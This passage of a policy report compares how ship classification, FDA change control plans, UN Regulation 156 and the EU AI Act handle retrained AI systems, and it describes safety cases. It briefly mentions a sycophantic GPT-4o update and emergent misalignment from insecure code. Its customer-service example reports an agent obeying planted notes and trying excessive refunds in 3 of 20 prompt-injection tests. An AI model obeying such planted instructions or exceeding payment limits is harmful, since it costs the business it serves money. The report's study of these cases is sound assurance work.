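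UR E22 could fill part of the gap, but it may not apply, because it excludes navigation systems required by SOLAS and an autonomous system that does the same work may well count as one. However, the Code lists UR E22 among the standards that can help show that software is reliable. If the flag state chose to use it, the supplier would have to run a regression test. The supplier could replay recorded encounters through the old and updated models and look for changed decisions in head-on meetings and overtaking, which the update wasn't meant to affect.

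The flag state could also solve the problem by stating in the Record's table of survey requirements for each system that any retraining of the collision-avoidance model requires a survey. But each flag state would have to think of adding this, and an owner can register a ship elsewhere. The certificate would then lapse, but the new flag state could issue another without the requirement.

IMO made the Code goal-based, so it describes the results a ship must achieve and leaves much of the method open. This allows for unfamiliar technology but can leave a surveyor with little to check against. IACS's *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* describes the lack of specific requirements for the hardware and software of autonomous systems as the main barrier to their development. IACS is writing recommendations on risk assessment and on communications with autonomous ships. Neither title suggests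 a rule about when a software update needs a survey, although the risk assessment recommendation could help an owner decide.

### DNV's notations for autonomous ships

Classification societies can be more specific in their own rules. DNV's AROS class notations cover autonomous and remotely operated ships. According to DNV, a notation shows which functions (navigation, engineering, safety or other operations) a ship can perform autonomously or remotely. It also shows the mode (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy) and whether control is on board, off the ship or both.

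The notation AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC), for instance, is for a ship whose navigation system advises the crew on some parts of a voyage and steers under supervision on others. The crew and remote operators can both control it. According to DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping*, the requirements also cover the remote centre and its connection to the ship.

Before AROS, engineers had to work out safety requirements separately for each project. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work for DNV, write that this led to inconsistent interpretations and a lot of extra engineering. A common set of notations should help with both problems, and it gives buyers and insurers a quick summary of what the ship can do.

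This summary would not reveal the *Siskin*'s update, because the ship's notation would be the same after the retraining. The ship would still navigate autonomously under supervision, with control both on board and ashore. A change from supervised to full autonomy would appear in the notation immediately. A label that describes an AI system's type of use is helpful, but it needs to be accompanied by a version number.

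### What DNV recommends when models change

DNV addresses retraining more directly in its AI guidance, which also covers other industries. When it launched its recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV (2023) warned that a conventional DNV certificate, normally valid for three to five years, "could be invalidated with each collected data point".

DNV's warning is too strong for a model like the *Siskin*'s, which changes only when the supplier installs a retrained version. It would fit a model that kept learning at sea. New data can also weaken a certificate when the model hasn't changed, for example by showing that the ship regularly meets a kind of fishing boat that wasn't in the tests.

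More practically, DNV recommends repeating the assurance at least as often as the system changes. If the supplier retrained the *Siskin*'s model every three months, somebody would have to update the evidence four times a year, but a surveyor might visit only once. DNV (2026), announcing a later position paper, repeats the point and calls for monitoring, fresh evidence and new risk evaluations as models, data and operating conditions change. DNV sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in recommending more of it, but that doesn't affect the argument.

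DNV's *AssuranceOps* explains how this could work with the example of a model that detects obstacles from a ship's cameras. The developers begin with a claim, such as that the ship can navigate safely in fog. They divide it into smaller claims, for instance that the vision model copes with poor visibility and that, if it does, the navigation system remains reliable. They support each claim with test results, simulations and monitoring logs. Together, the claims and evidence form a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

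Because a safety case attaches evidence to particular claims, developers can see which claims an update might affect. DNV recommends connecting the safety case to the software that trains and monitors the model, so that developers revisit the argument whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence becomes available.

DNV also gives examples of drift, in which a system becomes less safe without being updated. A camera may wear out and produce poorer images, or the ship may visit a new port with unfamiliar objects in the water. Operators may also come to rely on the automation in ways its designers didn't expect. None of these would have been caught under IACS's proposal, because the version number would stay the same. Monitoring might catch the worn camera fairly easily, but it would be harder to notice that an operator had stopped looking at the screen.

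The article lists "Which changes require re-verification, and what evidence can be reused?" among the questions that ordinary monitoring of a model doesn't answer. DNV offers a method for answering it case by case but sets no general threshold. That is reasonable for a company that advises on fields as different as ships and health care, but it leaves the decision to the people running the system. The recommended practice is also voluntary.

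DNV suggests dividing the safety case into modules and re-examining only those that a change affects, to save money. On the *Siskin*, the supplier could keep its evidence about how well the cameras work in fog, because the update didn't touch them. But if the supplier re-examined only the collision-avoidance module, it would miss the operator's lost six minutes. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* warns that risks can come from interactions between the AI and the rest of the system, including its users. The supplier would therefore need to trace the update's effects through the whole ship and the remote centre before deciding which evidence it could keep.

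## Changes approved in advance: medical devices and cars

The *Siskin*'s owner and flag state could disagree about the retrained collision-avoidance model because nobody had settled beforehand which kinds of retraining were acceptable. In the United States, a company that sells medical devices can agree on acceptable changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before training the new model. The rules for car makers are looser. An authority certifies the company's process for updating software, and the company then judges most updates itself.

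### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The maker generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its model every few months would have to apply each time or leave known errors in place.

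FDA suggested an alternative in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022, in a section of the US Code called *Predetermined change control plans for devices*. The maker submits a plan for future changes with its application for the device. If FDA authorises both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without another application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives FDA's detailed advice, and the current version dates from August 2025. The advice is not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan generally breaks the law, and FDA can seek to have the device seized.

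A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** This lists a limited number of specific changes. It also states how often updates may come, whether software or staff will install them, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
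- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself and of all the changes together.

The last part would have been useful to OpenAI in April 2025, when it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked beneficial on its own.

FDA considers some kinds of change suitable for a plan. A maker may retrain a model to make it more accurate, let it accept images from more brands of scanner, or improve it for a subgroup of the patients it already covers, but the device must keep its intended use. FDA will also consider plans for models that update themselves, and suggests that makers set "guardrails" to limit these updates.

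### An X-ray model retrained on new hospitals' data

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads chest X-rays of patients with feeding tubes and moves the X-rays that probably show a misplaced tube up the radiologist's queue. Its change plan lets the maker retrain the model on new data and support more X-ray machines. FDA uses letters in place of numbers for the pass marks, so the figures here are invented.

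The original model flags 88% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of well-placed ones unflagged (its specificity). Under the plan, the maker may release a version retrained on new hospitals' images if its sensitivity is at least 92%, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval no lower than 90%. The retrained version must also have a specificity of at least 88% and a sensitivity of at least 85% at every hospital in the test.

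The maker retrains the model and tests it on 3,000 X-rays from six hospitals that supplied none of the training images. The model catches 558 of 600 misplaced tubes, a sensitivity of 93% (confidence interval roughly 91% to 95%). It wrongly flags 264 of the 2,400 well-placed tubes, so its specificity is 89%. The lowest sensitivity at any hospital is 87%. The update passes, so the maker can release it without further FDA approval. It does so, revises the label and files the results in its own records.

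Small differences would have changed the outcome.

| Update | Test result | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new hospitals' images | 93% sensitivity, 89% specificity, at least 87% sensitivity at each hospital | Release it and keep records |
| Retrain on a different set of images | Same overall, but 79% sensitivity at one hospital | Record the failure and keep the old version |
| Retrain, but take the right answers from old written reports instead of the panel of radiologists named in the protocol | Passes every limit | Apply to FDA again |
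| Add detection of collapsed lungs | 93% sensitivity, 89% specificity | Apply to FDA again |

In FDA's own example, the new function for collapsed lungs uses the same image database and is as accurate as the old one, but it gives the device a job that the plan didn't mention. The amount of retraining hardly matters, which avoids the main problem with rules based on the size of a change. FDA thinks most changes to a device's indications (the conditions and patients it is meant for) would be difficult to assess beforehand.

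The specificity limit is tied to the original model because small losses can add up over successive updates. If each version only had to come within two points of the one before, five updates could all pass and together lower specificity from 90% to 80%, doubling the false alarms. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and its immediate predecessor.

Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If that older device has changed under a pre-approved plan, the U.S. Code requires the comparison to be with the version FDA cleared. Otherwise a competitor could rely on a version that FDA had never examined.

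Test images also become less reliable with reuse. If the maker tries twenty retrained models on the same 3,000 X-rays and keeps the one with the best score, part of the improvement will be luck. FDA therefore asks makers how they will keep the test data away from the developers and what they will do if they reuse it.

At least one company has published an account of updating a device under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes new software for Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training, and it could not be materially worse than the previous version for any of the subgroups tested. The company could reuse its targets because the device's diagnostic purpose had not changed.

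### How many devices have a plan

Few makers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) looked at 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a PCCP, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found plans for 22 radiology devices that FDA cleared in 2025. Those two groups add up to 50 devices, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years, so the researchers must have used different definitions or records. The records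 are also unreliable, since FDA's database and the device's public summary disagreed for 9 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

It isn't clear why the number is so low. Dabek and colleagues suspect barriers that nobody has identified yet. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that an FDA official said in 2025 that some companies propose plans for changes that wouldn't have needed a new application anyway.

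The public evidence is weakest on monitoring after approval. In its guidance, FDA asks makers how they will track performance in use, what will trigger retraining and whether they can roll back a bad update. In the radiology study, the public summaries contained neither continuous monitoring nor any threshold for retraining. The full plans may contain both, since companies can keep trade secrets out of public documents, but a hospital choosing between two products can't check. In late 2025, FDA was still asking for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*).

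Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" for improving devices. They may be right, but showing it would require comparing how devices with and without plans perform over several years, not just counting plans and reading summaries.

### UN Regulation 156 and software updates for cars

In most of the world outside North America, a car maker needs type approval before it can sell a new model. An authority tests examples of the vehicle type, and the maker can then sell any number of cars that match. But software updates can change a car after it leaves the factory, so it may no longer match the approved type. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the car maker Stellantis, noted that manufacturers wanted to add new functions, such as driver assistance, to cars already on the road. UN Regulation 156 is meant to ensure that the software "is and stays compliant" with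 the approval.

The regulation requires the maker to have a software update management system, which is a set of procedures rather than a computer program. According to the testing company UL Solutions, the maker must, among other things, know which cars need an update, check that the update is compatible with each car's configuration, and work out whether it affects the type approval. If an update fails halfway, the maker must be able to restore the previous state.

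In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority (RDW) or a technical service it appoints audits these procedures. RDW's *Software updates* states that the resulting certificate lasts at most three years and that RDW keeps checking in the meantime. The certificate covers the company's procedures, not individual updates, and each vehicle type must also meet requirements of its own.

Cars also carry a software identification number, the RXSWIN, for the functions that UN regulations cover. The X stands for the regulation number, so the identifier for steering, under Regulation 79, is R79SWIN. According to UL Solutions, the maker assigns it, and an inspector can read it from the car to check whether the steering software is approved. IACS similarly asked for an autonomous ship's record to show the certified software version.

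Before releasing an update, the maker has to consider whether the update would require changes to the entries in the approval file, leave the car no longer covered by the test results, or alter any function in a way that affects the approval. If it would do any of these, the maker has to go to the authority, which may decide that the existing approval still holds, extend it after further checks, or require a new one.

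An update that corrects the names of radio stations affects no approved system, so the maker can send it out under its own procedures. If an update makes the lane-keeping system steer harder in sharp bends, the maker needs at least an extension before releasing it, because the tests in the file measured the old steering. The R79SWIN also has to change. The maker could reasonably classify some updates either way, such as one that makes the steering computer start faster.

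The identifier only partly solves this problem. UL Solutions recommends a unique number for each software version, but the regulation requires a new one only when the change leads to a new or extended approval. If the maker wrongly decides that an update is harmless, the number stays the same and an inspector sees nothing unusual. However, the authority must keep the documents behind an approval available for ten years after production ends, according to Lexploria's copy of the regulation.

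Regulation 156 therefore leaves more to the maker's judgment than FDA does. An FDA plan specifies the changes and the pass marks, while an auditor under Regulation 156 mainly checks that the company has a sensible process for deciding on updates. The audit works well for preventing confusion about which software is running where. Procedures like these could have helped xAI in July 2025, when a code update accidentally restored old instructions to Grok. They help less when a company understands an update, tests it and installs it correctly, but misjudges its effects.

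The UN's working groups are still revising the regulation. An amended version may require makers to change their update procedures, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May 2026 officials were discussing whether to give separate components identification numbers and how to number approvals for software updates.

Automated driving software makes decisions in situations that nobody has reproduced on a test track, so UN guidelines on assessing automated vehicles add monitoring in service. The maker collects data from cars on the road, reports safety problems to the authority and checks whether the original assessment was right. Situations that the original tests missed can then go into the tests for later vehicles.

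### Can a developer describe its future changes?

Approving changes in advance has two large advantages. Patients get improvements sooner, and the developer has to commit to pass marks before it sees the results. A company that has spent six months on a new model will be tempted to decide that a disappointing score is good enough. The X-ray maker can't accept a sensitivity of 79% at one hospital, because it agreed to the 85% minimum beforehand.

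The drawback is that the regulator may never look closely at the finished update. FDA doesn't intend to review changes made according to an authorised plan, even when the maker later applies for something else. It relies on the maker to test honestly and keep accurate records. The classification societies' rules for ship software also rely on records, but a surveyor reads them at the annual survey.

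Both regimes rely on the maker being able to describe acceptable changes, or recognise unacceptable ones, before they reach users. So does the EU AI Act, which exempts changes that the provider set out beforehand, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail is needed. This is reasonable for the X-ray model because it has one job and radiologists can establish the right answer for each image. Its main errors are missed tubes and false alarms, and the maker can count both. A radiologist also reads every X-ray eventually, so a bad update mostly causes delay.

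A general-purpose model has no such list of jobs. If OpenAI had written a plan for GPT-4o in early 2025, it might well have listed retraining on users' feedback as a planned change and promised that scores in maths, coding and safety would not fall. The April update would probably have passed. Nobody would have thought to list training on insecure code as a cause of general misbehaviour before Betley and colleagues found the effect. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that even leading models are poor at predicting such side effects.

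New abilities are another difficulty. In one of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that detects when intensive-care patients become unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it starts. The maker needs a new authorisation because it wants to advertise this ability. Without the advertising, the update might have stayed within the plan, and little harm would have followed, because doctors wouldn't be relying on the predictions. But if retraining makes a chatbot better at helping someone design a pathogen, users can discover this whether or not the developer mentions it.

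Often the company applying for approval doesn't control the changes. A clinic's chatbot may run on a model from OpenAI or Google, which can update it at any time. FDA raised this problem in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no new policy. One idea in the paper, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), is a confidential file in which the developer of the underlying model would make several commitments, including notifying device makers of updates. Submitting the file would be voluntary, and a large AI company may see little reason to do so for a small medical customer.

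### Limiting effects instead of listing changes

The best reply to these objections is to approve limits on what the system does and let the developer make any change that stays within them. A certifier could let a chatbot's developer retrain it freely, as long as the new version endorses a user's dangerous plan in no more than 1% of test conversations and scores no higher than the approved version on a test of dangerous biology. (These limits are invented too.) The developer wouldn't need to know that feedback from thumbs-up buttons causes flattery, or that training on insecure code causes wider misbehaviour, if it noticed the result.

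The FDA's discussion paper leans towards this approach. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, describes ten areas in which a maker might have to show that its device performs well. They include recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty and keeping to its role when users try to persuade it not to. The tests would apply to the finished product as patients or doctors use it. After a change, the maker would test the same abilities again, whoever made the change. For a clinic's chatbot built on an OpenAI model, this is much more practical than listing every change that OpenAI might make to the model.

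To set a limit on an effect, somebody still has to think of the effect in advance and find a way to measure it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. But this is easier than predicting causes, because there are far fewer kinds of serious harm than ways to alter a model. Each incident can also lead to a test that applies to every later update, provided the limits can be revised. Regulation 156 requires a new review of the maker's procedures every three years, whereas FDA's guidance sets no expiry date for a plan.

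Developers could also tune their models to the tests, as Abraham and Bucknall warned. Keeping the test questions secret would help, and so would letting an expert tester's objection delay a release.

Monitoring could catch some of what the tests miss. FDA is asking whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version at one moment and that monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. The firm would profit from the change, but its argument is a good one for many devices. FDA's paper received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

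Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a single failure could do. If a retrained X-ray model starts missing tubes at one hospital, the radiologists there should notice within weeks, and the maker can restore the old version. But monitoring is a poor substitute for testing when one failure could be catastrophic. If an updated model gives one user real help with a biological weapon, restoring the old version the next day would not undo that help. For dangers like that, an examiner needs to test the new version before anyone can use it, and be free to try things that are not on the agreed list.

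## The EU AI Act: expiring certificates, substantial modification and updated model reports

The EU's AI Act seldom requires an outside examiner to test an updated AI system before people use it. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires systems for sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, to pass an assessment before they go on sale and another after a substantial modification. A few of these systems need a certificate that expires, as a ship's does. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, get no certificate, but developers of the most capable ones report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and update their reports as the models change.

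### Who assesses a high-risk system

The Act classifies a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also be high-risk. The system's provider, usually the company that develops and sells it, must show that the system meets requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight, among others.

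In some cases the checking is done by a notified body, a testing or certification organisation that a national authority has designated for the work. *Article 43* sets out who assesses which systems, and *Article 44* limits how long a certificate can last.

| System | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as recognising faces in a crowd | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the EU's technical standards | Four years | 2 December 2027 |
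| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The provider | No certificate | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the safety law for that product; often a notified body | Five years | 2 August 2028 |

Most of the listed uses are in the middle row. A company that sells a hiring tool, for example, assesses its own product and issues what ISO/IEC calls a declaration, which has no expiry date. The Commission may later extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must first consider whether there are enough notified bodies.

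Most of these rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities were not in place. In February, VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) still described the standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, as forthcoming.

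The delay affects biometric systems, whose providers can avoid assessment by a notified body only by applying the standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. If neither exists when the rules start to apply, every provider of a biometric system will need that assessment.

Systems already on sale get more lenient treatment. If a company sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that type of tool without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Shipping has a similar arrangement for construction rules. For software, the arrangement gives the provider a reason to delay improvements, since a better design could subject its product to all the rules.

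### What counts as a substantial modification

The fullest discussion of the Act's rules on change is *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. A change to a high-risk system already in use is a substantial modification if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose that was assessed. The system then counts as new and needs another conformity assessment.

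CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to consider existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are very likely a substantial modification, and because the retailer made them, it becomes the provider and takes over the legal duties.

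Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it each year on the latest applications, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. Lowering the score requires no new code or data, only a different setting in the vendor's interface, but it could still change which groups get interviews. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidance on which changes count as substantial modifications.

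The Act is also unclear about which changes count as substantial modifications. Its definition requires that a change does affect compliance, but *Recital 128*, in the preamble, covers any change that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system. Under the recital's wording, a plausible risk that a retrained model no longer complied would be enough to require a new assessment. The definition probably prevails, since a preamble has less legal force, and it would let the provider skip the assessment if its own tests found nothing wrong. A good deal therefore depends on the quality of those tests.

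CERRE points out that the EU's general guide to product rules lets a company undergoing a new assessment keep its test results for anything the modification did not affect. The difficulty is knowing what the modification affected, as it was with the *Siskin*'s navigation software.

### Changes planned at the first assessment

A provider can avoid reassessment by describing a change in the initial conformity assessment. Article 43 expressly applies this to systems that keep learning in use, provided the technical documentation describes the changes. According to CERRE, the system must remain within the limits of the original risk assessment.

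The exemption resembles the American plans for medical devices, except that no regulator has to authorise the plan for a hiring tool. The provider writes the plan and approves it in its own assessment. CERRE notes that providers can choose strategically how broad to make that first assessment. A provider that describes a wide range of future updates will need fewer reassessments later, and for most of the listed uses nobody outside the company has to approve the range beforehand.

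### What a notified body can do

The Act is much closer to ship classification when a notified body has issued a certificate. Suppose a company sells a system that recognises banned spectators in a football crowd, and wants to retrain it. Under *Annex VII*, the company must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a full new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Unlike the *Siskin*'s owner, the company can't make that decision itself.

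The notified body can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests and run its own if it is not satisfied. It can access the model's parameters, but only after trying all other reasonable means. It also periodically audits the company's quality management and may retest certified systems during these audits. The Act sets no interval for the audits, so it has no equivalent of the automatic suspension that follows a missed annual survey.

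If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it can set a deadline for the company to fix the problem, much as a classification society imposes a condition of class. Unless the company does so in time, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. *Article 45*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires it to report these decisions and any refusals to the national authority. The company needs a reassessment to renew a certificate, so even an unchanged system is examined again at least every four years.

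A company can normally choose its notified body, but must declare that it has not made the same application to another one. This stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most lenient answer, but not from trying another body after a refusal.

The July 2026 amendment makes the AI Office responsible for the outside assessments of a small group of systems, mainly biometric ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission passes the work to a notified body. The company still pays, but the Commission appears to choose the examiner, which a shipowner's flag state does not do.

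Since July, the periodic audits in Annex VII have also applied to AI in regulated products. The amendment that extended them doesn't extend the duty to announce intended changes to the AI system, so that duty has to come from the law on the particular product.

### Monitoring after sale

*Article 72* also requires the provider of any high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. The provider must collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from customers, and check that the system still complies. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

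For a self-assessed hiring tool, monitoring is the only routine check on gradual change. It could also catch problems that the test for substantial modification misses. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of the alarms on the ward afterwards. The maker of the first system recalibrates it, within its approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But its scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarms become less reliable although nobody has altered them.

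Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Article 72 requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", so the makers might notice. But they would need data from each other or from the hospital, and each could reasonably think the problem was someone else's.

### Model reports for general-purpose models

The Act places continuing duties on developers of general-purpose models, without requiring a certificate or setting an expiry date for approval. These duties are heaviest for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Developers can meet them by following the EU's Code of Practice or show compliance in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

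The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers models with systemic risk and not the systems that other companies build from them. Before releasing such a model, the developer assesses its risks and sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers them acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds. The examples in the chapter include:

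- a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies, for instance after further training, new tools or more computation per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- new evidence that the earlier tests were inaccurate, or much better testing methods

If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the new version. Otherwise it has a "reasonable" time to do both. The AI Office should receive the updated report within five business days after it is finished.

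A developer must also update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as no riskier than a model already shown to be safe. Six months is much shorter than the four years for a biometric certificate, but long compared with the week between OpenAI's two launches in September 2026.

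Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests. It chooses what triggers them, which might be a date, an amount of training or a wider release. A worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment. These evaluations could work rather like a ship's annual survey, except that the developer's own staff can do them.

For full assessments, the chapter normally requires qualified independent evaluators in addition to the developer's staff. The developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe as an accepted reference model, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. After release, the developer should also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with fewer safeguards where one exists. These provisions are stronger than anything the Act requires for a hiring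 tool. But they depend on the developer first deciding that a change is material, a judgment OpenAI got wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model and have one recalled. The July amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with powers to inspect premises and impose fines. The Office can therefore examine both the model and the product when one company makes both.

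### One update under both sets of rules

Suppose that in March 2028 an AI developer trains its general-purpose model further on users' ratings and releases the new version. Another company's hiring tool, first sold that January, uses this model to rank applicants for shop jobs. Before the update, the tool shortlisted 30% of applicants over 50 and 31% of younger ones. Afterwards it shortlists 22% and 33%, because the new version ranks applicants with breezier cover letters higher.

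The model's developer has to consider whether the training has materially undermined its case that the systemic risks are acceptable. The Code concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Age bias in shortlists is largely unrelated to these, so the developer can probably release the version without updating its report first. If the model is among the developer's most capable, the AI Office will learn about the change from the next six-monthly update, which may not mention hiring.

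The company that sells the hiring tool has more to do. The update hasn't changed the tool's purpose, but it has affected its accuracy and made it less fair to older applicants, both of which bear on compliance. If the company's original documentation allowed new versions of the model only when shortlisting rates for the two age groups stayed within three percentage points of each other, this update falls outside the plan. The company must then keep the old version, correct the problem or carry out a new conformity assessment, which it would do itself.

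If the company had written in its documentation only that it would adopt new versions from time to time, it might claim that it had planned the change. CERRE's reading of the exemption would count against that claim, because the larger gap between age groups is a risk that the first assessment didn't cover. But an authority could object only after finding out about the gap.

The company may also not know that the model has changed. CERRE finds that the Act contains little on how companies should notify each other of modifications. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information it needs, and since July 2026 this rule has expressly covered suppliers of AI models. Breaking the rule can now lead to a fine. A careful company would insist on advance notice of every new version and enough time to test it, though a small firm may struggle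 to get these terms from a large AI developer.

### The compute threshold for companies that modify models

Many companies fine-tune a general-purpose model that someone else developed. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat such a company as the provider of a new model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation, the cutoff is a third of the Act's threshold for that type of model. The Act's threshold for models with systemic risk is 10²⁵ operations. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. Under the guidelines, further training by the original developer does not create a new model, however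 much computation it uses.

The threshold is a poor guide to whether behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by training a model on only 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example contains 500 word fragments and the model has 200 billion parameters, one pass through the data takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per fragment. The threshold, a third of 10²⁵ operations, is nearly a million times higher.

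Checking for a change in intended purpose can also miss changes in behaviour. GPT-4o was a general assistant both before and after the April 2025 update that made it sycophantic. CERRE adds that a general-purpose assistant usually has no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved purpose to compare its current use with. Personnel staff might begin by asking it to summarise CVs and gradually come to rely on it to compare candidates. An AI agent might start screening applicants as one step in a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it for hiring.

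The best argument for both measures is that a company can apply them before it acts. It can estimate the computation for a training run in advance and read a description of a product's purpose without running tests. Under a rule based on changed behaviour, the company would learn its duties only after it had trained and tested the model. Thousands of companies fine-tune models, mostly for harmless reasons, and the AI Office could not examine them all. CERRE recommends predictable criteria, with numerical thresholds where feasible, and warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrower definition, were among the members that supported or contributed to CERRE's series, but the concern is reasonable.

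This is a good reason to use compute to decide who has to write a model's documentation, but a weak one for using it to decide whether anyone should test the model again. For high-risk systems the Act partly avoids the problem, because a change that affects compliance can require a new assessment however little training it involved. The company in the fine-tuning example would therefore have to meet the high-risk rules if it offered its model as a hiring tool. But if it offered the model as a general chatbot, it would fall below the compute threshold and outside the list of high-risk uses, and neither set of rules would require it to check what the fine-tuning had done.

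Updates that are not substantial alone can also add up to a substantial modification, and CERRE suggests checking for this periodically. For the hiring tool, this would mean comparing the current version with the one in the first assessment, as the FDA recommends for medical devices. The check would take relatively little work if the provider had kept the original version and its test data, and nobody would have to decide in advance which update mattered.

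## Safety cases that are updated with the system

After every update, the hiring tool's provider has to work out which of its old test results still apply. A safety case, like the one DNV sketched for a ship's cameras, makes this easier because it records why each result matters. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and nuclear power stations, whose designs stay fairly stable once approved, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. AI systems change much more often, so several groups of researchers have proposed ways to revise a safety case along with the system, as part of what they call continuous assurance.

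### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, a claim is a statement that could be true or false, evidence is usually test results or records, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument also rests on assumptions, which the author should write down.

Srivastava (2026) uses an invented customer-service agent as a small example of how to apply *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The agent answers questions about a shop's policies and can issue refunds up to a limit. The shop wants to try it on 5% of its support tickets for 30 days, so the main claim is that the agent is safe enough for this trial.

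One supporting claim is that the agent cannot pay out more than the limit. The argument is that a separate server checks every refund and ignores whatever the model writes, so somebody who tricks the model still can't get more than the limit. As evidence, testers force 60 attempts to exceed it, and the server blocks them all. The claim assumes that the agent has no other route to the payment system.

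Sixty attempts without a failure put the server's failure rate below about 6%, which is good enough for this trial because the shop had set a limit of 10% beforehand. A first round of 25 attempts, also without a failure, had not proven that the rate was within the limit, because it could still have been as high as 13.7%.

Another claim failed outright when testers planted notes in documents that the agent reads. In 3 of 20 tests, the model obeyed the note and tried to issue an excessive refund. The case for the trial therefore relies on the server, not on the model's judgment.

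### Linking claims to measurements

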